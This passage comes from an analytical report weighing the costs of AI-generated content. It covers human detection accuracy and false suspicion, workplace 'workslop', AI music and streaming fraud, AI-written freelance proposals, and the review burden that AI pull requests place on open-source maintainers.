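People can also avoid AI-generated content without technology by sticking to authors they already know, or to private groups where members vouch for what they post. This costs no money, but it shuts out the unknown writers whom readers ignore in Kuhle's model. A "human-made" certificate could help those writers if readers believed it. A dishonest author can get one as easily as an honest author if it rests only on the author's word. The certificate is a better signal if the certifier examines drafts or interviews authors, but someone has to pay for those checks.

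Visits, installs and subscription prices give only a rough idea of the time and money people spend avoiding AI-generated content. They don't show how much of this content a filter lets through, how many genuine items it hides, or whether it saves its users any time. A platform could find out by giving the filter to a random half of its users and comparing what the two groups see and how long they spend searching.

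### Suspicion of genuine work

People who can't tell the difference also make false positives. The table shows both sides for the experiments that report them.

| Items judged | AI items recognised | Genuine items recognised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice clips | 61% | 67% | Barrington and colleagues |
| Photographs and AI images | 76% | 74% | *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* |
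| Everyday images | 58% | 80% | *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* |
| Video clips | 57% | 64% | Sarfraz and colleagues |
| Articles, judged by novices | 57% | 48% | Russell and colleagues |
| Articles, judged by frequent users of language models | 93% | 97% | Russell and colleagues |

These errors matter more when most content is genuine. Suppose 10 of every 100 clips in a feed are synthetic, and a viewer is as accurate as those in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues. The viewer would distrust about 38 clips, of which 32 would be genuine. Someone as accurate as the frequent users in the last row would distrust about 12, of which 3 would be genuine. People would probably be less suspicious in an ordinary feed than in an experiment about AI, so the estimate of 38 is probably too high.

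In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers answered "AI" for about 47% of the clips, when half were AI-made. This doesn't support the paper's claim of a general bias toward assuming that videos are synthetic. Viewers did show that bias with real nature footage, which they took for AI slightly more often than not. Xue and colleagues found almost no overall bias either way. Each study tested people only once, so neither shows whether seeing more synthetic content makes people trust genuine content less.

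Some book buyers already voice suspicions of AI authorship in their reviews. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers and had a language model score how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship. Overall, 4.4% of the reviews raised this suspicion. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of only 37 reviews) and about 3% for all other books. Gardening books had the second-highest rate, 5.7%, with complaints about AI-generated pictures and authors who didn't seem to exist.

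Some reviewers had specific evidence, such as passages that looked like pasted ChatGPT answers. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, which could hurt an author who had never used a chatbot. Dibia doesn't establish who wrote the books, so we don't know how many of the accusations were fair. Fair warnings are also easy to miss, since the book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

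Dibia also cites research on the "Replicant Effect", which found that people trust apparently AI-written text less when they believe they are reading a mixture of human and AI writing. Most of the internet is now such a mixture, and since most readers can't tell which texts are which, some of this distrust must fall on human writers. Platforms can also mistake human work for AI work. 404 Media mentions an artist who had to fight to get Pinterest's "AI modified" label taken off her work.

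People seem to value human origin when someone tells them about it. In another study that Dibia cites, 565 participants rated identical paintings lower if they thought an AI had made them. But the lower ratings cost participants no money, so they don't show that anyone would pay more for a human painting. Similarly, 69% in Deezer's survey thought AI music should earn lower payouts, but nobody asked them to pay more for their own subscriptions.

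### Workslop

Employees can't easily skip an AI-generated document that a colleague sends them. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* uses the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took about two hours to deal with. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

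BetterUp sells coaching to employers as a solution to this problem, so it has an interest in large numbers. The $186 a month seems to apply only to the 40% or so of employees who receive workslop, because applying it to all 10,000 would give over $22 million a year, more than the reported total.

Most of the two hours isn't due to AI. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher says employees reported spending only about 20 minutes more than they would have if the sender hadn't used AI. If the dollar figures count the full two hours, AI's additional cost is about a sixth of those amounts, or $31 a month for each affected employee and $1.5 million a year for the company.

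Even the 20 minutes is an estimate, made from memory, of how long a different document would have taken. The respondents also decided for themselves what counted as workslop, which they put at 15.4% of the work content they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale*. If they are no better than other people at recognising AI text, that share probably includes some bad documents that colleagues wrote without AI.

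The employer pays for most of the lost time through wages, but the sender may lose the respect of colleagues. Fortune (2025) reports that about half of those surveyed thought workslop senders were less creative, capable or reliable. Many recipients are senders too. UNLEASH (2025) cites a survey in which 53% admitted that some of their own work might be workslop.

### The case that readers gain

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2025) argues that slop keeps spreading, even if it has little value, because people want more content than humans can supply. The internet has plenty in total, but each person would enjoy some very specific things that nobody makes because the audience is too small to cover the cost. The paper's examples include a conversation with a simulated Power Ranger and a realistic picture of yourself walking on the moon.

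As an invented example, suppose 50 people would each pay $2 for videos about a forgotten local railway, but nobody makes them because making them by hand would cost $300. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the audience can gain $99 in total, even if the videos are mediocre. But if a platform also shows them to 10,000 people who don't care, and each spends two seconds scrolling past, those people lose about five and a half hours in total. If their time is worth $20 an hour, that is a loss of $111, which is more than the gain. In this example, slop does good if it reaches only the people who want it, so the platform's choice of audience matters as much as the cost of production.

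Kommers and colleagues also argue that slop may have artistic value that critics will recognise later. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's illustrations as kitsch, but Rockwell now has his own museum. This is a fair warning against snobbery, though we can't use it to predict which of today's slop will last. In some of the paper's other examples, slop helps the producer more than the audience, as when employees churn out documents they don't believe in or dictators generate propaganda. The paper contains no measurements, so it can't show how often readers gain.

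Some evidence suggests that many readers like AI writing when they don't know its source. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated readers and 28 people with graduate training in writing compared AI excerpts with passages by expert human writers. When the AI worked from a prompt with examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. The general readers favoured the AI for writing quality, choosing it in 50% to 62% of comparisons depending on the model, but they barely agreed about which passages were better. Their tastes may vary widely, which would fit the idea of many small unserved audiences, or many of them may have seen little difference and picked almost at random.

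## What happens to buyers and employers in online marketplaces?

A reader who skips a dull AI-generated post loses a few seconds, but in a marketplace, synthetic content can also take money from sellers who have never dealt with the person who uploaded it and make good job applicants harder to pick out. Unusually detailed figures on these problems are available for music streaming and freelance hiring.

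### Music

The French streaming service Deezer has checked for synthetic music since January 2025. Its software looks for traces that music generators leave in the audio, which people usually can't hear and which vary by generator. Deezer initially counted 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (ChannelNews, *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*), and the number had doubled by June 2025 (VICE, *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams*). Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* covers the following months. Later figures come from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), and from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

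| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily uploads | All other tracks per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | | |
| June 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | | |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | | |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | just over 50% at peak | about 90,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | just over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

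The figures in the last column are rough, and they include music made partly with AI as well as anything the software missed. But they have barely changed, which suggests that AI tracks have added to other music rather than replaced it. The growth in AI tracks seems to have paused since June.

Few people play fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer puts them at 1% to 3% of all its streams, and it judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If 85% is typical, real listeners playing AI tracks account for less than half a percent of streams. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) notes that listening hasn't risen to match the uploads. The low share may not reflect demand alone, because Deezer keeps the tracks it flags out of its automated recommendations and editors' playlists, and it gives this as the reason the share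 is low.

The fraudster has automated accounts play a track and collects the royalties. Suppose a service divides $1 million among artists according to their share of 250 million plays. If a fraudster adds 5 million fake plays, they collect about $19,600, all of it from other artists' payments. Listeners pay the same subscription and the service pays out the same $1 million, so neither has an immediate reason to notice.

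AI helps people commit streaming fraud by supplying so many tracks that they can spread fake plays across them without any single track attracting suspicion. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty to a scheme in which bots streamed hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, generating more than $8 million in royalties. Still, Deezer's percentages imply that AI tracks account for only about a tenth to a third of the fraudulent streams on its service.

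Deezer withholds royalties from streams it identifies as fraudulent and says that, as a result, AI-generated music has minimal effect on human artists' income on its platform. A study that Deezer took part in forecasts that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. That forecast covers the whole industry and is far larger than anything in Deezer's own listening figures.

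Deezer pays for this protection. It runs the detection software and, since June 2025, has labelled albums that contain AI-generated tracks. By October 2026 it had tagged more than 14 million of them. In April 2026 Deezer announced that it had stopped storing high-resolution versions of AI tracks, and in July it said it would delete AI tracks that were tied to fraud or that nobody had played for at least six months. It recovers some of the expense by licensing the software to others, and Billboard uses the software to check which songs in its charts are AI-generated.

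Honest musicians are harmed less, when the software flags their work by mistake. Deezer, which sells the software, says it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks. About 90,000 tracks besides the AI-generated ones arrive each day, so that would be at most nine mistakes a day, or some 3,300 a year. Deezer also stops recommending flagged songs, which makes an unknown artist's song more likely to go six months without a play, after which Deezer may delete it.

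Listeners' losses are harder to measure. In the 2026 edition of its survey, Deezer found that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. When it checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services that October, nearly 57% had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, and a large library can easily contain one such track, but many listeners are probably wrong about what they have saved. They may not be worse off, since they presumably saved the track because they liked it. In the same survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter such music out, down from 45% the year before, while 61% said they would try it at least once out of curiosity. Subscribers who object to AI music have so far had to read the labels, but Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI tracks, albums and artists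 from search results.

Deezer is a small part of the market, and its rivals do less about AI-generated music. The Next Web (2026) reports that Apple Music's executives say more than a third of the tracks uploaded to the service are fully AI-generated, and that Apple, Spotify and Amazon have mostly used only labels and badges. If these services still recommend such tracks, AI music could get a larger share of real listening and royalties there than on Deezer.

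### Books and product reviews

Reimers and Waldfogel found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. This matters more to buyers than a similar share of AI songs would, because a book costs money up front and a bad one can waste hours before the reader gives up on it. A subscriber can judge a song in a few seconds and pays nothing extra for it.

Falsely selling a book under a real author's name can harm both buyers and the author. In August 2023 the American writer Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and believed were AI-generated. Amazon took them down after she publicised the case. Anyone who bought one would have paid for advice Friedman never gave, and she would have taken the blame for its quality. An author with fewer followers might have struggled to get Amazon's attention, or might never have found out about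 the books.

Practical guides can do worse damage. In the same month, the New York Mycological Society warned that AI-written foraging guides were appearing on Amazon and other shops. Beginners can't judge a mushroom guide's accuracy by reading it, as they could judge the quality of a novel, because they lack the knowledge they bought the guide to get. The society sensibly advised buying only from known authors and foragers, but this reduces sales for knowledgeable first-time authors. Amazon limits how many new titles an account can publish in a day, but a single dangerous guide can still hurt somebody.

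Buyers usually rely on reviews to avoid bad products, but chatbots have also made reviews easier to fake. Suppose a kettle has 40 genuine reviews that average 3.5 stars. Twenty fake five-star reviews would raise its average to 4.0, perhaps putting it above an honest competitor at 3.9. The competitor would then lose sales with no way to see why.

Besides the text, a seller who wants fake reviews needs accounts that look real, and often purchases to go with them, and a language model supplies neither. Cheaper writing therefore probably matters less for fake reviews than for stories or cover letters.

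In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who have no experience of the product, including AI-generated fakes. Businesses that knowingly break it risk civil penalties. A real customer may still use a chatbot to write up an honest opinion, because the rule prohibits deception rather than AI writing. The rule also doesn't apply to sites that merely host what others post. Sellers who order fake reviews therefore bear the legal risk, but platforms and wary buyers still do much of the work of finding them.

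### What a tailored proposal used to reveal

Employers value a cover letter only as a sign of how the applicant will work, much as they value courses in Spence's model.

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs worth $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how well it was tailored to the job, such as whether the worker had evidently read the post and understood the task. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. They measured a worker's effort by the time between opening the job post and applying.

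Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half on a proposal, but employers could still learn something from that effort because the same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when spending longer on it. Among workers who got the job, those whose proposals scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring (about 3 points) were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Much of that link disappeared once Galdin and Silbert accounted for effort, which suggests that good proposals predicted good work largely because both came from people who put in effort.

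Employers were willing to pay for tailored applications. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Clear English, a professional tone and a mention of the right skills made no measurable difference, presumably because a worker could perfect these once and reuse them in every application.

### What changed after ChatGPT

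In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave paying members above a certain tier a button that writes a tailored proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who has used it. Galdin and Silbert's before-and-after comparison looks like this:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considers (estimated from clicks) | 12 | 17 |
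| Average proposal score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut with the same effect as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last three figures in the right-hand column come from the spring and summer of 2024, when the button had been in use for about a year.

Proposals written with the button averaged 11.9, a score that few people had reached without it. Among these proposals, those that took workers more time scored slightly lower. Scores also stopped predicting which of the hired workers would do the job well. The time workers spent on an application still predicted this as well as before, but employers can't observe that effort directly and could no longer infer it from the text.

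Proposal scores vary more than before because many workers still send generic text. Employers can easily tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference now means much less.

Galdin says in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. As applications increased, an employer who read them all would have gone from reading about 2,600 words per job to about 6,900. Employers avoided most of the extra reading by raising the number of applications they considered from 12 to only 17.

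Much of the burden therefore fell on applicants. Each application took less time to prepare, but the number of applications rose so much that all the applicants for a job together spent roughly 68 minutes applying, up from 43. They were still competing for one small job, and each application was less than half as likely to win it as before.

### What one tool did

A comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of AI, since other things changed on the platform too. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, come closer by studying the launch of the button. They compared workers whose membership included the button with those whose membership didn't, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how closely the important words in a letter matched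 those in the job post.

Access to the AI writing button made workers' letters more tailored, especially for workers whose earlier letters were generic. Most users accepted the AI's text, and they submitted over three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute. Access may also have raised the chance of a callback, counted as the employer opening a private chat, by 0.38 percentage points from a base of about 7.4%. However, this result didn't hold up in the study's own robustness checks.

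The effect on the market as a whole is clearer. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch, and the link with job offers disappeared. The drop came within a month and lasted to the end of the data. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the workers who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT instead, but those who wrote their own letters experienced what economists call an externality: they lost a good part of the reward for doing so because other people could now get a similar letter with one click.

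Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs led to interviews, hires or completed work, or in what workers asked for or earned. They also saw no large jump in applications after the launch, perhaps because Freelancer.com limits how many each member can send per month. So AI may explain less of the doubling in Galdin and Silbert's longer data than it appears to.

The hiring rate can stay steady even if employers fill jobs with less suitable people, and completion rates may be too crude to reveal the change. Neither study had a direct measure of ability.

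### What a simulation adds

To estimate who gains and who loses, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. In the model, workers differ in ability and in their cost of doing a job. Each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal, and effort is easier for more able workers. Employers see the price, the proposal and facts such as the worker's record, then hire whoever seems the best value. Assuming that workers chose sensibly given their chances of being hired, Galdin and Silbert inferred workers' ability and costs from their prices and effort.

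They then simulated a market in which writing is free, so employers learn nothing from a proposal and judge workers by price and record alone. Compared with the earlier market, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers who need higher pay have the largest drop in hiring, 24%, because they can no longer justify their price with a good proposal. Workers with low ability and high costs see the largest percentage rise, 39%, though they are still unlikely to be hired.

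In these estimates, losing the information in proposals does harm for three reasons. Proposals were employers' best source of information, and a worker's visible record is a weak substitute because it explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers then rely more on price, and the workers who charge the least tend to be slightly less able than average. If able workers had charged the least, employers choosing on price would have hired them anyway, and the loss of proposals would have done much less harm.

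The total gain to workers and employers falls by only 1%. Average pay falls by 5%, and workers as a group lose 4% of what they gain from the market. Employers end up very slightly better off because lower pay more than offsets weaker hires. Employers are best placed to pay for better screening but would therefore have little reason to do so, and the able workers who need it can't arrange it themselves.

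These results are for an extreme case. In the real market of 2024, a better proposal was still worth $14.85, more than half its earlier value, so employers were learning something from proposals. The simulation also keeps the number of applicants at its old level, which probably makes the outcome look too good, and gives employers no new way of judging them, which probably makes it look too bad. I trust the direction of the shift from more able to less able workers more than its exact size. Cui and colleagues found that pay didn't change, which is some evidence against the 5% fall, at least in the first five months.

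In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) model job applicants who have access to generative AI and find that it can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. Galdin and Silbert suggest that it might reduce them where jobs are plentiful, because applicants have less reason to exaggerate and could use AI to explain which kind of work suits them. But on a platform with 63 applicants per job, applicants mostly use AI to look good.

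### How employers respond, and whom that burdens

After the button appeared, employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs and reviews and which a chatbot can't write. The link between a worker's score and the chance of a callback grew by 22%, according to Cui and colleagues. The link between tailored letters and callbacks fell by about half among employers who had hired on the platform before, compared with 28% among those who hadn't.

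Relying on work records takes employers almost no effort, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A worker with no reviews could once make up for that with a careful proposal. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applications from workers who had never won a job on the platform rose from 13% to 21% after ChatGPT, just as getting a first job became harder. If a record reveals as little about ability as their model implies, employers are also relying on a signal that is hard to fake but not very informative. That may be too pessimistic, since Galdin and Silbert infer ability from prices and proposals, and reviews could capture qualities such as reliability that neither shows.

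Employers elsewhere have other options, but each shifts the burden somewhere different. A skills test is harder to fake than a letter, at least if the applicant takes it under supervision. But asking all 63 applicants for an hour's work would take 63 unpaid hours in total, for a job that pays about $108. Testing only a shortlist of five would cut this to five hours, but the outcome would then depend on how the employer chose the five, and choosing by reputation would exclude newcomers.

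A referral lets an employer rely on the judgment of someone who already knows the applicant's work. It saves the employer time, and it is believable because the referrer's own reputation is at risk. Applicants without contacts in the field don't benefit, however good their work is.

AI screening is the cheapest response for an employer with hundreds of applications. It can read all of them, whereas the employers in Galdin and Silbert's data never looked at some, so it might help an unknown applicant. But it relies on the same text that is no longer informative. A program that rewards tailored applications would now mostly reward people who used AI to write them. When it rejects someone by mistake, the applicant loses the job and the employer doesn't see the error.

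**Paid trials** put more of the cost on the employer. Galdin and Silbert suggest contracts that encourage short exploratory hiring, so that employers learn about ability from the work itself. Freelancer.com already lets employers split a job into stages and pay for each separately. An employer could pay two unknown workers $20 each for the first stage of a $110 job and give the rest to the better one. If both completed the same stage, the employer would pay $20 for duplicate work, but the worker not chosen would still earn $20 and perhaps a first review.

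Trials are difficult for permanent jobs because an applicant may have to leave another job to do one. Employers filling these jobs may also face greater pressure. Cui and colleagues cite a report that applications on LinkedIn rose by 45% in a year, with generative AI widely believed to be a major cause. They also warn that other signals may be weak or missing for first-time job seekers and college applicants, who have no past employers to review them.

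## How much extra work falls on people who maintain open-source code?

Anyone may read, use and change the code of an open-source project. The work of sorting what strangers send in falls on the project's maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes and are often unpaid volunteers. An employer on Freelancer.com can leave most of 63 applications unread and still fill the job, but maintainers can't ignore submissions as easily, because some submissions fix real faults in programs that millions of people rely on.

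Outsiders mostly contribute through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer must review before merging them into the project's code. AI tools can now write a pull request from a single sentence of instructions. Some can also find a bug and submit a fix with little human involvement.

### Why saying no takes time

A contributor copies the project's code, changes the copy and asks the maintainers to adopt the change. Automated tests usually run first, and a maintainer can quickly reject a change that fails them. If it passes, the maintainer reads the changed lines and decides whether they do what the contributor says, whether they fit the rest of the program and whether anyone needs them. This can take several rounds of questions and revisions. Once the change is merged, the project has to maintain it for years, usually without the contributor's help.

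Changes that work but shouldn't be merged create a lot of extra work for maintainers. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb (2026) describes AI-generated code that solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom instead of its cause. Lamb, who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, adds that human contributors often make the same mistakes. One pull request there began with more than 1,200 changed lines of code and tests, and had 191 when the project merged it after several revisions. In another case, different people sent a series of patches for the same part of the program. Each patch handled a new kind of query but made others return wrong answers, which is hard to notice without knowing the whole system.

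Explaining why a contribution was rejected also takes time. Maintainers used to see that time as an investment, because a beginner who learned from the comments might become a regular contributor. Lamb writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that review comments now often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. Lamb could ask an AI the same questions directly, so going through the contributor only adds work.

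### Two very different counts

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure the extra volume. Its title compares the problem to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a server with requests. Afroz and colleagues collected 1.2 million pull requests, dated January 2023 to December 2025, from 294 widely used projects in a directory that helps newcomers find tasks. They modeled the normal weekly level and variation in the first two years, used the model to forecast 2025, and compared the forecast with what happened.

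The projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than forecast, an increase of 6.8%, or about 27,000 over the year. For one-time contributors, meaning people who sent a project only one pull request or issue (a bug report or suggestion), the share of pull requests that maintainers merged was 9 percentage points, or 18%, below the forecast. This implies that maintainers merged about four in ten, compared with a forecast of about half.

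That 18% applies only to one-time contributors, who sent about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests. The figures imply that about 50 more of their pull requests went unmerged each week across all 294 projects, or one per project every five or six weeks. Repeat contributors sent nearly all the extra pull requests, and their merge ratio was only 3.5% below forecast.

Individual projects also differ widely from the average. Weekly pull requests to Kibana, a data-visualisation tool, rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 equals about a third of the excess that Afroz and colleagues estimate for all 294 projects. Elastic develops Kibana, so the company's own employees probably wrote many of these pull requests.

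The forecast can't show that AI caused the increase, because the researchers couldn't see who used AI and had no comparable projects without it. Anything else that made 2025 busier could have produced the same result. When they tested the method by pretending that the change had come in January 2024, it found no false effect for pull requests but did find one for issues, so their results on issues are weaker. The overall merge ratio was only 1.1% below forecast, a smaller drop than in either group of contributors, although the mix of the two groups barely changed. This inconsistency is possible because each series had its own forecast, but it suggests that the exact percentages are rough.

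Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted only pull requests that maintainers called slop. They searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or label, and removed 173 false matches by hand. This left 1,786 pull requests from July 2024 to July 2026, in 76 projects. The machine-learning library transformers and the Python package click accounted for about 42% of the total, while half of the 76 projects had fewer than five. Maintainers merged only 11 (0.6%) and typically closed the rest within about six hours.

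Both results can be true, although one suggests a large increase in work across open source and the other a smaller problem limited to some projects. Afroz and colleagues counted all pull requests, good and bad, and stopped at the end of 2025. Maintainers of the 10,000 projects flagged fewer than 200 pull requests that year. Most of the flagged ones came later, when the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to more than 300 in May, June and July. The 27,000 extra pull requests in 2025 came mainly from repeat contributors, whose work maintainers usually merge. Much of the increase was therefore probably useful, but maintainers still had to review it.

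Flagging also misses a lot of slop. Many maintainers close a bad pull request without labelling it, or use a word the researchers didn't search for. Seven of the flagged pull requests disappeared from GitHub, which hosts all these projects, before the researchers could read them, and others may have vanished earlier. Maintainers also can't flag slop they haven't opened yet or that they merged because it looked fine. Raskin and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

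Some of the flagged work may not be slop. In 117 cases, the maintainer gave no reason more specific than that it looked AI-generated. The share of merges is tiny partly because few maintainers would label something slop and then accept it, so it doesn't measure how often AI-written pull requests succeed in general.

Plausible pull requests, which nobody flags and someone has to read properly, probably take maintainers much more time than obvious slop. The median flagged pull request changed only 37 lines. If maintainers spent ten minutes on each, all 1,786 would have taken about 300 hours over two years, which is a lot for the two worst-hit projects but little for most of the others.

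### When the queue keeps growing

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and the total was still climbing when Lamb wrote about it on 1 December. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in less than three hours.

The computers that run the project's tests also fell behind. Tests that used to start within a minute or two sometimes waited more than seven hours. The maintainers solved this by running the tests on each contributor's own GitHub allowance, so the people causing the load now supply the computing time. The maintainers can't hand off the work of reviewing in the same way, but they now limit outsiders to three open pull requests at a time.

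Established contributors also often wait weeks for Lamb to get to their work, which Lamb admits is partly from starting too many things at once. Lamb now plans to give priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, work that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Employers on Freelancer.com likewise turned to reputation. Lamb used to put newcomers first and acknowledges that they now have trouble building the record that would give them priority, but trusts that motivated ones will find a way.

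A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers suggests that many other projects are under pressure. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents estimated about one in four incoming pull requests was low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there named burnout as their top concern. The survey question grouped low-quality and AI-generated work together, so we can't tell how much there was of each. People on projects that receive many such pull requests may also have been more likely to respond.

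AI also helps maintainers, three in four of whom use it to vet contributions, for example by summarising a change or looking for errors in its logic. In Kuhle's model of readers and papers, checking keeps pace with writing only if the effort it takes falls at least as fast. The survey respondents who use AI estimate that it saves them about half of their coding time and a little over 40% of their reviewing time. If these estimates are right, checking has fallen slightly behind writing, and the savings are smaller on harder work.

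Some evidence suggests that reviewers are coping by looking less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing comments per thousand lines at 36% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with traceable AI use, and at 46% for the rest. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so this doesn't prove that reviewers were careless. But pull requests written with AI help were also less likely to receive a formal human review, typically by about 8 percentage points.

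### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used much better data, from inside one software company. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told each developer to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests.

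| | Before the order | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in ten months. He and colleagues can attribute about a 1.5-fold gain to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and AI may or may not explain it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

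The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, so the company saw no sudden drop in quality. This is good evidence that AI-written code is not mostly slop, but weaker evidence that less review does no harm, because developers undo only the mistakes they notice. The study had no data on defects, service failures or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Since the total had tripled, about nine times as many changes went in without a person reviewing them. In Kuhle's model, readers who run short of time similarly stop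 checking work by authors with good reputations.

A company is better placed to take this risk than an open-source project because it knows who its developers are and can hold them responsible. It also pays the people who write and review its code, so it has a reason to weigh the extra output against the extra work. In open source, the contributor and the reviewer usually have no common employer to do this. Maintainers also have to consider that a stranger may be hostile. One developer quoted by Afroz and colleagues warned that some people build realistic GitHub profiles to slip malicious code into software that others depend on.

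### Why people keep sending code that nobody asked for

GitHub displays each user's contributions on a public profile, which recruiters look at when they search for programmers. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), a maintainer, describes three pull requests from someone who had done almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018. They corrected spelling and grammar in the code's comments. An AI model had made the corrections and added its name as co-author. The changes were harmless and correct, but Neil concluded that they weren't really about the project and closed all three without comment.

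Reporting a security flaw can bring a similar reward. Each confirmed vulnerability normally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public international catalogue of security flaws, and its entry credits the person who reported it. Neil's project has become more selective about issuing these numbers for minor flaws.

A record of accepted contributions used to signal skill and commitment because it took effort to build. AI makes it easier to imitate, as it did with tailored job proposals, but here much of the checking falls to maintainers, who have no part in the hiring. The applicant's profile looks better but is less reliable for employers, and a maintainer spends an evening reviewing spelling corrections. The evidence on contributors' motives, however, is mostly guesswork by annoyed maintainers. Lamb thinks that most contributors mean well and don't realise how a prompt like "find and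 fix bugs in open source projects" affects maintainers.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) argue in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that reviewers' time is a commons, a shared resource that people can use up. In Garrett Hardin's 1968 example, each herder gains from adding another animal to a shared pasture, but all of them share the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Similarly, a contributor gets full credit for a pull request but does little of the work of reviewing it.

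The comparison with Hardin's herders works well for people who both contribute and review, since they will eventually wait longer for reviews of their own code. It works less well for someone who only wants a line on a CV. The herders eventually lose their own grazing, but this person loses almost nothing if the project closes and can move on to another, so the case is closer to an ordinary externality.

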